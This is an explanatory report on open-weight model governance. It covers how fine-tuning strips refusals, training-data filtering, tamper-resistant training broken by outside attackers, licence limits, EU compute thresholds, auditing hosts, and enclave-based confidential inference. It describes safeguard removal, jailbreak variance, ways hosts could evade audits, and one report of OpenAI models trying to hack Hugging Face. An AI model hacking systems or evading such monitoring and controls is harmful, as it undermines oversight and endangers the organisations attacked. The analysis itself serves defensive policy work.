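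METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and nobody asked it whether OpenAI should release the model. The exercise also left out some ways the model could become more dangerous later. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for good reasons and publish the result, which an attacker could then build on. Training methods will also improve while the weights remain available.

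Even so, this test was much more serious than those other developers reported. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release.

### Open models since gpt-oss

The reassuring results of August 2025 apply to a model that is now far behind. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

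OpenAI used different simulated networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with gpt-oss's scores of zero. The evaluators also gave Kimi K3 initial access to a weakly secured network with no active defence. But they concluded that it could attack small, vulnerable company networks on its own under those conditions. In a separate test of exploiting Chrome browser flaws, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of a target system, which the American models did in 20 of 41 tasks.

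Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the attacks, so a criminal wouldn't have needed to remove them. Refusal training can delay misuse, even briefly, only if the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests.

UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, with six months as his best guess. The developer of a closed model can use this time to warn software makers and help them fix their products, but its classifiers and account bans have no effect on an open model that catches up half a year later.

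Moonshot left a short gap between selling access to Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. The model became available on July 16, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 27 as the latest planned date for releasing the weights. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have monitored use, changed the safeguards or called off the release. Staged release places little burden on a developer, and a longer gap would give outside testers more time. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

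### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. The best evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological threats. The models still performed poorly on the subject after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

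The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues. It also removed many harmless documents, which would matter more to a company selling a biology assistant. O'Brien and Casper were lead authors on both works, so the later one isn't an independent assessment of the earlier one.

It does, however, report the main weakness, which is that the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web and collect such documents themselves. A model without this knowledge may be worse at choosing what to search for, as a person would be, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

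OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without the same cuts. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in other respects and about half the material in the reduced datasets remained. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on an entire field of science than on a narrow topic or a habit such as rudeness.

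Cybersecurity knowledge is harder to filter out because finding a software flaw takes the same skills whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyber-related training data but kept general coding data. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

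That is a real reduction, and Moonshot gave up some performance to get it. But the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of the ability without reversing it. A score of 81% on a test designed by the developer also suggests that the model still had substantial knowledge.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection in the Financial Times report, that a model with no knowledge of dangerous subjects may be too "naive" to detect malicious use. This is a serious drawback for a hosted model, where a separate classifier and the model itself can each catch misuse that the other misses. It matters less for an open model, because a malicious user would remove the model's own safeguard anyway.

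### Training against tampering

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model but tries to make the safeguards hard to undo. For example, researchers have simulated attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Developers of these defences often report that the safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

Other researchers have usually broken these safeguards much sooner than the inventors' own tests suggested. This is also common in computer security, where the inventor of a defence is rarely the best person to test it. Casper and colleagues report that the best result under outside attack was only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and ordinary safety training has often failed within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

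Even a defence that survives thousands of training steps may barely hinder an attacker, since the survey estimates that an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger problem, although nobody seems to know how much bigger. A company deciding whether to publish a dangerous model shouldn't rely on tamper resistance yet.

Developers don't report relying on it either. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families from different organisations, as of October 2025.

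| Model and developer | What the report includes on removing unsafe data | What it includes on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper on malicious fine-tuning |
| Granite-3.3 (IBM) | A dedicated section | Nothing |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia) | A paragraph each | Nothing |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) | One to three sentences each | Nothing |
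| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.5 (Z.AI), EXAONE-Deep (LG), Llada-8B (GSAI-ML) | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance or releasing the model in stages. Developers may take safety measures they don't document, and some of the passages on data are about later safety training, not the original training data. Several developers publish separate classifiers for their models, but users can run the models without them.

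Meta, which isn't in the table, has also reported little publicly. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Meta assesses its open models and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds adequate safeguards. But according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework. This makes it difficult to know whether the framework has ever changed a decision.

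### What a licence can do

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model. Removing the model's refusals doesn't in itself breach the licence. Özcan and colleagues explain that such licences mainly cover copyright and redistribution, and don't restrict particular applications. Meta has used its own licence, which bans certain uses, including military ones.

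Researchers linked to the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models despite the licence's ban on military use. If so, they clearly breached the contract, but Meta had no practical remedy. It couldn't switch off the copies, and an American company has little prospect of making the Chinese military obey a software licence. Özcan and colleagues cite the episode to show how weak such terms are in practice. Lawsuits to enforce use restrictions in open-weight licences seem to be very rare, if there have been any.

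A developer would first have to discover the breach. Researchers can test whether one model descends from another, and some developers could embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies their model. But ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make existing watermarks undetectable. Someone running an altered model privately also has no reason to let the developer inspect it.

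Licences probably have more influence on large companies, whose lawyers read them and whose products are public. Websites that distribute models can also delete altered versions that break their rules, without going to court. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find such models among the many uploads. GitHub, which hosts the safeguard-removal software the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that it bans direct support for unlawful attacks but allows source code with educational value. Deleting a file makes it harder to find but does not affect copies already downloaded.

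### When the EU treats a modifier as a developer

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to give certain users documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and protect them against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Toh and Jain).

The Act left unclear when someone who modifies a model takes on these duties. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (March 2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung asked for more clarity and reported that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to qualify. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines then proposed that a modifier should generally count as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

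For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. That is about one eight-millionth of the threshold, yet a run of that size could easily weaken a model's refusals.

Even the wealthy attacker in OpenAI's test might stay under the compute threshold. If an hour on a suitable Nvidia chip costs $2 and delivers 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Crossing it would cost nearly $5 million.

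A threshold based on computing power makes sense for finding companies that have practically built a new model, and it spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. But it is a poor way to find dangerous modifications, because removing safeguards takes so little computing power. A lower threshold would catch many more harmless projects, and the people who publish models for criminals would probably ignore it.

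The one-third test is guidance, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Williams and colleagues favour putting some of the burden on the original developer, who would have to reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The original developer of an open-weight model can meet its duty only before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice similarly encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to users.

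### The case for releasing weights

People have good reasons to want a model that its developer can't control. A hospital or bank can run gpt-oss on its own machines without sending its records to anyone. The companies that objected to Anthropic storing prompts for 30 days could avoid that problem by running an open model themselves. But a developer can't offer this privacy to legitimate users without also offering it to criminals.

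Open models also make users less dependent on a supplier, because, as UK AISI points out, the provider can't alter or discontinue them. A firm using downloaded weights would be able to keep working through an episode like the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, or through a falling-out between its country and Washington. Toh and Jain, who oppose open release of the most capable models, also count adaptation to neglected languages among the benefits of open models.

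Outsiders can examine an open model much more thoroughly than one behind an API. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure what Meta's refusals concealed only because Meta had published the weights. UK AISI's researchers also need access to weights for some of their safety work. Open models can help defenders too. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off.

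Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Only two of the image and video models they examined came with any mention of removing harmful training data. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of text models, but they warned against taking that as proof of safety.

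Publishing gpt-oss seems reasonable given what OpenAI knew in 2025. The model was useful, OpenAI had tested it after modifying it as an attacker would, and similar models were already available. The case for release is weaker for a model that can break into company networks. Its developer would give up the ability to respond when a response might matter most, and the model could still do harm even if a rival had already released a similar one.

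## Quality differences between hosts of the same open-weight model

Most users of a large open-weight model lack the hardware to run it, so they pay a host, often a company that has no contract with the developer. The host chooses the software and settings and may compress the weights, while the customer sees little more than the model's name and price. The developer can't control any of this, but it can send requests to the host like any other customer and check the answers.

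### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company's open-weight model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, and customers had no easy way to check. In 2025, Moonshot published a free tool, the K2 Vendor Verifier, to help customers choose a host based on more than cost and speed.

The verifier checks tool calls, the short structured messages a model sends to make another program do something, such as search the web. An AI agent may need dozens of them to finish a job, so even a low error rate can be a serious problem. If 2% of calls fail and a job takes 50 calls, about 36% of jobs will have no failed calls.

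The test sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, EvalScope's documentation for an adapted version. One score falls when the model misses tool calls it should make or makes unnecessary ones. The other is the share of tool calls in valid form, for example a search request that includes the search terms.

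An engineer who ran the test on vLLM, free software that many hosts use, at first got much worse results than Moonshot's own service. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, all of them valid. The same model on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid.

Most of the problems came from the chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. vLLM was leaving out the marker for the start of Kimi K2's reply, so the model continued the user's text. Another fault inserted a piece of code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty. vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels weren't in Moonshot's format.

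After Moonshot corrected the templates, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The score for calling tools at the right time reached 84%, but roughly a quarter of the calls were still invalid. Some were for tools the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a separate program called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. Customers had been crediting the model with work done by other software, which didn't come with the weights.

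Some commercial hosts also did badly. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites results in which hosts of Kimi K2 scored up to 38 percentage points lower on similarity to the official service. For DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, another Chinese open-weight model, the largest gap was 19 points.

Moonshot expanded the verifier in April 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, which cover the host's settings, reading text in images, other visual tasks, long mathematical problems, tool calls and programming. The mathematical problems are long because short tests can miss the damage compression does to long answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on sixteen Nvidia H20 chips, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to do one.

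Moonshot also began giving hosts early access to models so they could find faults before customers did, and it promised a public leaderboard. The announcement includes scores only for Moonshot's own service.

### Why identical weights behave differently

Compression is the most obvious possible cause of these differences, because it saves a host money but lowers quality somewhat. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 different values, but in 4 bits it can take only 16. Compressing a model from 16 bits to 4 therefore rounds each weight to the nearest available value and cuts the memory needed to about a quarter.

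The software used to run a model can affect its performance even when the model hasn't been compressed. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on several widely used programs, keeping the weights, hardware and main settings the same. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

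Two of Ollama's defaults explained much of that gap. It penalised the model for repeating words, but a mathematical solution has to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points.

Rounding causes smaller differences that are harder to remove. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidates for the next word are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Pape and colleagues found that such effects could move scores by a few points in either direction. Eliminating these effects would mean giving up optimisations that hosts need for speed.

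Hosts sometimes also add text to the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the number of tokens that hosts counted in a prompt with the number the official template should produce. Of 75 open-weight endpoints (each one model at one host) on the marketplace OpenRouter, nine had extra tokens. The largest addition was 25 tokens, enough for a short instruction, but five endpoints added only one. That token may just be a duplicate start marker, although Ollama's results show that even this can hurt quality.

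A host can also shorten the context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that context limits varied between hosts of the same model in late 2025, so one host might not be able to process all of a long contract. Some hosts also reported failed requests as successes, so a customer's software might not detect the failure. Several of the researchers work for the company that collected the data. That company routes requests between hosts, so it benefits if customers think the choice of host matters.

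### gpt-oss in August 2025

OpenAI's gpt-oss had similar trouble within days of its release. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the larger model on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores and how they changed after some hosts made fixes.

| Host | First results | August 20 |
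|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

The AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth about 3.3 points, and Amazon's small decline may mean nothing. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium.

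Microsoft was running outdated software and apparently didn't know until someone published a comparison. It had no obvious reason to want the difference in quality. A customer who tested the model with a few dozen questions and had no reference score would probably not have noticed it.

Hosts were more likely to make mistakes with gpt-oss because OpenAI gave it an unusual prompt format and published most of its weights in a fairly new 4-bit format. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* offers hosts a compatibility test. To pass, a host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures of correct tool use. OpenAI describes this as largely a "smoke test" for major faults and recommends running longer benchmarks too.

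### Testing a host from outside

Two models can get the same benchmark score and still behave differently. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing the answers themselves, using a two-sample test. An auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers from each, and tests whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

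The test first measures how well any two answers match by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then calculates a distance:

distance = average match among the reference answers + average match among the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If the models are the same, answers should match across the two sets about as well as they do within each set, and the distance should be near zero.

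Suppose the auditor prompts each model three times for a three-letter animal. The reference weights return cat, cat and cow, and the host returns cow, dog and dog. Identical words match in three positions, cat and cow in one, cow and dog in one, and cat and dog in none. Pairs of answers match in 1.67 positions on average within each set and 0.78 between the sets, so the distance is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.78, or 1.78.

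The auditor can judge whether 1.78 is large by calculating the distance for every way of splitting the six answers into two groups of three. Four of the 20 splits give a distance of at least 1.78. Chance would produce a result like this one time in five, so the auditor can't conclude anything about the host from three answers.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts in their simulations, with ten answers per prompt from each side. They set the test to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. It caught a typical alteration, such as compression or a watermark, 77.4% of the time (its median power). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals, but few customers would care about that difference.

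They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. The outputs of 11 endpoints, or 35%, differed from those of Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and several of Amazon's did, while Azure's and Together.ai's passed. An audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together.ai, but the company didn't see the work before publication.

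A failed test shows that an endpoint is different, but not necessarily worse. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found an endpoint that failed the 2024 test every time because it left out a space at the start of each answer. It passed after they put the space back.

Their own test sends each question to the host once and to the reference model 100 times. It then ranks the host's answer among those 100 by how likely its words are under the reference model. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 questions, about ten of the host's answers should then fall in the top tenth, and 30 would be suspicious.

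This test can use ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognise an audit and answer with the genuine model. It usually detected 4-bit compression better than the older method, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models. A host could therefore use moderate compression to save money without being caught. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) write that a host can also keep benchmarks from detecting a cheaper model by using it for only some requests.

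*DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter approach in which the host and the auditor share the random seed the model uses to pick each word. The auditor can then check individual word choices instead of averages, but the host has to cooperate.

An endpoint that passes a test may also change later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities that some hosts report for a single token. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability.

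Monitoring like this has to be cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an earlier project that ran benchmarks on five services and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The paper's own method usually needs only the first token of each answer. It can show that a model has changed, but not whether the earlier version was the right one.

### Refusals

None of these comparisons gives refusal rates for the same model at different commercial hosts. Moonshot's six checks don't include harmful requests, and OpenAI's recommended tests for gpt-oss cover tool use, mathematics, science and health questions. A host could pass all of these tests even if its copy of the model refused harmful requests less often than the developer intended.

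The nearest evidence comes from Pape and colleagues, who tried a standard set of jailbreaks on the small DeepSeek model with its safeguards intact. Its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending only on the software that ran it. The researchers ran the software themselves, so the result doesn't show how commercial hosts compare, but many hosts use the same programs.

The statistical tests can detect some deliberate changes. Zhu and colleagues secretly added jailbreak instructions to the prompts of two models, and their test reliably detected the change. It also detected fine-tuning on harmful answers after one pass through the training data. But an auditor can't use a test like this to tell whether a model has become more dangerous or safer. A host that adds a good filter against malware might fail because its answers no longer match those produced by the reference weights.

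Measuring refusals directly would not be difficult. Sending about 140 harmful requests to each of two hosts would, by a standard calculation, be enough to detect a difference between refusal rates of 95% and 85% four times out of five. A developer that already tests hosts on mathematics could add this test, but it would need the hosts' permission to avoid having its account suspended for abuse. The results would be more relevant to safety than anything on Moonshot's list.

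### What a developer can do about a bad host

Publishing hosts' scores can get accidental faults fixed quickly. Azure and Groq raised their gpt-oss scores to the top of the table within days, and no developer had to threaten them. Publishing scores works less well on a host whose customers mainly want a low price.

Scores are also more convincing when they come from someone who doesn't compete with the hosts. Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, measures other hosts against its own service, and advertised that service in the same newsletter as its verifier results. Its complaints seem justified, and the open-source tests let others check most of them, but a rival host could reasonably ask for an independent evaluator.

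Marketplaces can stop sending customers to a host, which the developer can't do. In *Kimi vendor verifier*, an online discussion of Moonshot's tool, the operator of one marketplace, Glama, wrote that the service had removed all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization", or how much they had compressed the model. The comment includes no evidence against any particular host, but it suggests that honest hosts lose business when nobody can tell them apart from the others.

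Refusing technical help is a weaker threat. Moonshot could deny early access to a host with poor scores, but the host could still download the weights on release day. Many fixes also go into free software such as vLLM, where every host can use them. If a host struggled without Moonshot's help, its customers would get the bad answers and might blame Kimi.

A developer could go further and certify hosts, testing them regularly and letting those that pass display a badge. The tests would have to be unannounced and use fresh prompts, because a host could otherwise prepare a special version of the model for them. In its announcement, Moonshot promises a leaderboard but mentions no certificate or penalty for a low score.

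OpenAI could probably use trademark law to stop an uncertified host from using the badge or calling itself certified, because the Apache licence on gpt-oss gives no general right to use OpenAI's trademarks. The licence does let a host say truthfully which model it runs. OpenAI might also object if a host sold a badly damaged model as plain gpt-oss, but it would have to show that customers were misled, and it couldn't make the host stop running the weights.

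A developer could also certify hosts for safety, requiring a minimum refusal rate, a working classifier and a contact who responds to reports of abuse. Banks and hospitals might insist on a certified host, which would give hosts a commercial reason to comply. But someone looking for a model that writes ransomware would choose an uncertified host.

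## Models locked to secure hardware on the customer's premises

OpenAI can't stop a bad host from running gpt-oss, because the host has a usable copy of the weights. A developer could instead deliver encrypted weights that only one approved program can decrypt, on hardware that keeps even its owner from reading them. The customer's data would stay on site, and the developer would keep some of the control it gives up in an open-weight release.

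### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes the design in detail. "Inference" means running a trained model.

Methods for calculating directly on encrypted weights exist, but they are far too slow for large models. The design therefore decrypts the weights only inside a secure enclave, a part of the machine whose memory is closed to all other software, including the operating system. The process has six steps:

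1. The developer encrypts the weights and copies the file to the customer's machine. The file can sit on an ordinary disk, because it is useless without a key that stays on the developer's key server.
2. The customer's machine starts the enclave and loads a small program that will run the model. The hardware calculates a hash of this program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
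3. The hardware puts the hash into an attestation report and signs it. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated. Anyone can encrypt a message with this public key, but only the enclave can read the message.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
5. If both are correct, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
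6. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The paper is mostly about secrecy, but the same check can keep a safety filter in place. The developer can build a classifier into the program in step 2, so that every request and answer passes through it. If the customer removes the classifier, the hash changes and the key server withholds the key. The customer can't run the model separately either, because the only readable copy is inside the enclave.

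Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the enclave has to cover the GPUs as well as the main processor. Nvidia's H100 has this protection built in. Designers can connect other chips to an enclave on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this leaves some security gaps.

The customer also has reason to be suspicious, since the sealed program would process its confidential records. The paper proposes letting everyone read the program's source code, which contains no secrets. Each party can then compile the code and check that the result matches the program in the enclave.

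The key server is an obvious target for thieves. If it runs in the developer's ordinary cloud account, someone who takes over an administrator's login could give themselves the key. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the server offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

Steps 4 and 5 also need some kind of connection. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry the report out and the encrypted key back in, possibly after every restart.

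### Lending a model to an untrusted borrower

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and the startup Mithril Security built a small working version in 2023. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" who lends a valuable model to a "borrower" to run on its own machine, but doesn't trust the borrower with the weights.

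The borrower's enclave starts with no model in it. It sends an attestation report to the custodian's server, which checks the report and sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before each answer, the enclave checks with the server that the borrower has requests left in its quota. When the quota runs out, the custodian can grant more requests or refuse.

The custodian can also turn off the server. The enclave then gets no approval for further requests and stops answering. Unplugging the network cable has the same effect, so a borrower can't keep using the model by going offline.

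Locking a model to secure hardware protects its weights from the customer and gives the developer a reliable count of requests, but the developer can't tell from the count what the requests contain. A customer using a chatbot to write ransomware would look the same as one using it to write invoices, provided that both sent requests equally often.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small medical model, on Intel processors without GPUs. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says the system may not be deployable as it stands, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still needed fixes. Mithril no longer maintains the underlying software. Still, the project shows that a quota and an off-switch are fairly easy to add once the enclave works.

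### Gemini in the customer's building

Google sells something much closer to a finished product, Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, its system for customers' own buildings. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and the air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in a Google-certified configuration, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves big enough for a whole operating system. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that earlier enclaves, such as the one Mithril used, had little memory and needed specially written software.

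According to Google Cloud's documentation, the server needs a constant internet connection, over which it and Google exchange a regular signal, or heartbeat. If the heartbeat fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google presents this as part of attestation, but it could presumably also cut off a customer by stopping the heartbeat from its side.

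The hardware is meant to protect Google's weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from outsiders. This version has been in public preview since September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). The documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model than Google's best, but Sambi announced previews of newer Flash models in April 2026.

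The air-gapped version has been on general sale since August 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) names three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI among the first users. The air-gapped version also supports confidential computing, but it can't exchange heartbeat signals with Google because it has no outside connection.

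Google seems to rely on its staff and its contract instead. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* offer Gemini only where Google operates the system, and forbid customers to download the model. Customers must keep the hardware in secured rooms, escort visitors and report any breach. Google may suspend a customer that breaks these rules, and customers must delete Google's models when they stop using the service. The terms don't mention an expiring key. Google's operators could presumably turn Gemini off, but it is unclear what would happen if a government customer didn't let them into the building.

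The same terms make the customer responsible for Gemini's output if the customer disables or changes the safety filters, or has Google do so. This applies only where the service permits such changes, and the terms don't specify where it does. Secure hardware can keep a filter in place, but that doesn't help if the developer has agreed to remove it.

Dave Driggers, chief executive of Cirrascale, which resells Gemini on single servers, made bolder claims in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). He said that the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off, and that an attempt to tamper with the server shuts it down and leaves a marker, after which it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To update Gemini, the customer either briefly connects the server to Google over a private line or swaps it for a new one.

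These are a reseller's claims, and they don't fit Google's documents very well. A Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs sounds like the connected version, which needs a constant internet connection. Google says it supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version. Google may have a third arrangement that it hasn't documented. The article also doesn't explain how a disconnected server would restore the model after a power cut.

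| | Mithril's demonstration | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Counts requests | Google receives a heartbeat | Logs stay on site |
| Block use | Only when the quota runs out | Not stated | Safety filters, which some customers may change |
| Update | Custodian can send a new model | Google manages the software | Software arrives on a portable drive |
| Withdraw access | At once | About 30 minutes after the heartbeat stops | Through Google's operators and the contract |
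| Check integrity | Attestation at the start | Attestation over a constant connection | Possible on site, but no live report to Google |
| In use? | No | Public preview | Yes, since August 2025 |

### Anthropic's work on confidential inference

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for the company's own servers in which a small program, the loader, is the only software that handles decrypted weights. Engineers can keep changing the rest of the server's software without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only code that Anthropic's build system has signed, which means that several engineers have reviewed it.

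This should protect the weights from someone who breaks into the server, and protect users' prompts from most of the people and programs around them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses similar methods to assure iPhone owners that Apple can't read their requests. Anthropic still depends on its cloud suppliers for physical security, partly because some AI chips don't fully support enclaves.

Anthropic's joint paper with Pattern Labs lists delivery to customers' premises as one use of the technology, but Anthropic hasn't described such a product. In June 2025 it called the work early research and was still building its own version. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that Anthropic and OpenAI will both launch services like this by mid-2027, which suggests that neither had done so when the post was published.

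Anthropic suggests that a future loader could refuse to run the model on a request unless a safety classifier had signed that request. An intruder who controlled everything except the loader and the classifier still couldn't get an unfiltered answer. This idea is more relevant to enforcement than anything in the current design, but Anthropic gives it only half a sentence, so the company may never build it.

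### What the developer still can't see

An enclave can check the model's integrity and keep a filter in place, but the developer can't learn how the model is used unless the enclave sends back data. The classifier could report only the category and severity of each alert rather than whole prompts, as OpenAI has proposed for its zero-retention customers. On an air-gapped network, the developer could ask for a signed summary of these alerts before renewing the customer's licence. A bank might agree to that, but an intelligence agency probably wouldn't.

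If the developer receives no reports, an attacker inside the customer's organisation can try one jailbreak after another without having the account closed. The enclave could count blocked requests and lock itself after too many, much as Mithril's version stopped at a quota. But a careless or malicious employee could then shut down the service for everyone.

The filter also becomes outdated. If someone publishes a new jailbreak the day after delivery, the developer can't adjust the classifier on a disconnected machine to catch it until the next update. The developer can refuse to renew the licence of a customer that hasn't installed the update, but this has no effect until the current licence expires.

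### A 30-day licence with no connection

A developer can prevent a model from starting by refusing to release the decryption key. But if the enclave has already decrypted the weights, the model will keep running unless the enclave's program also checks for an expiry date.

Suppose a developer delivers a model with a 30-day licence to an air-gapped site, and a courier brings a new licence each time the old one runs out. The developer then learns that someone is misusing the model and decides not to renew the licence.

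After the developer decides to stop a copy, the copy can run for up to 30 more days, depending on when the next renewal is due. If the decision is equally likely to fall at any point between renewals, the copy runs for 15 more days on average. At one request per second, it would answer about 1.3 million requests in that time.

A sensible customer would want each new licence early in case the courier was late. If the developer sends each licence five days before the old one expires, the copy can run for up to 35 days after the developer decides to stop it, and for 20 days on average. Google's connected version would stop about half an hour after Google ended the heartbeat.

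A seven-day licence would cut the original average to 3.5 days. But the site would need 52 deliveries a year instead of about 12, and a late delivery could leave a hospital without its software.

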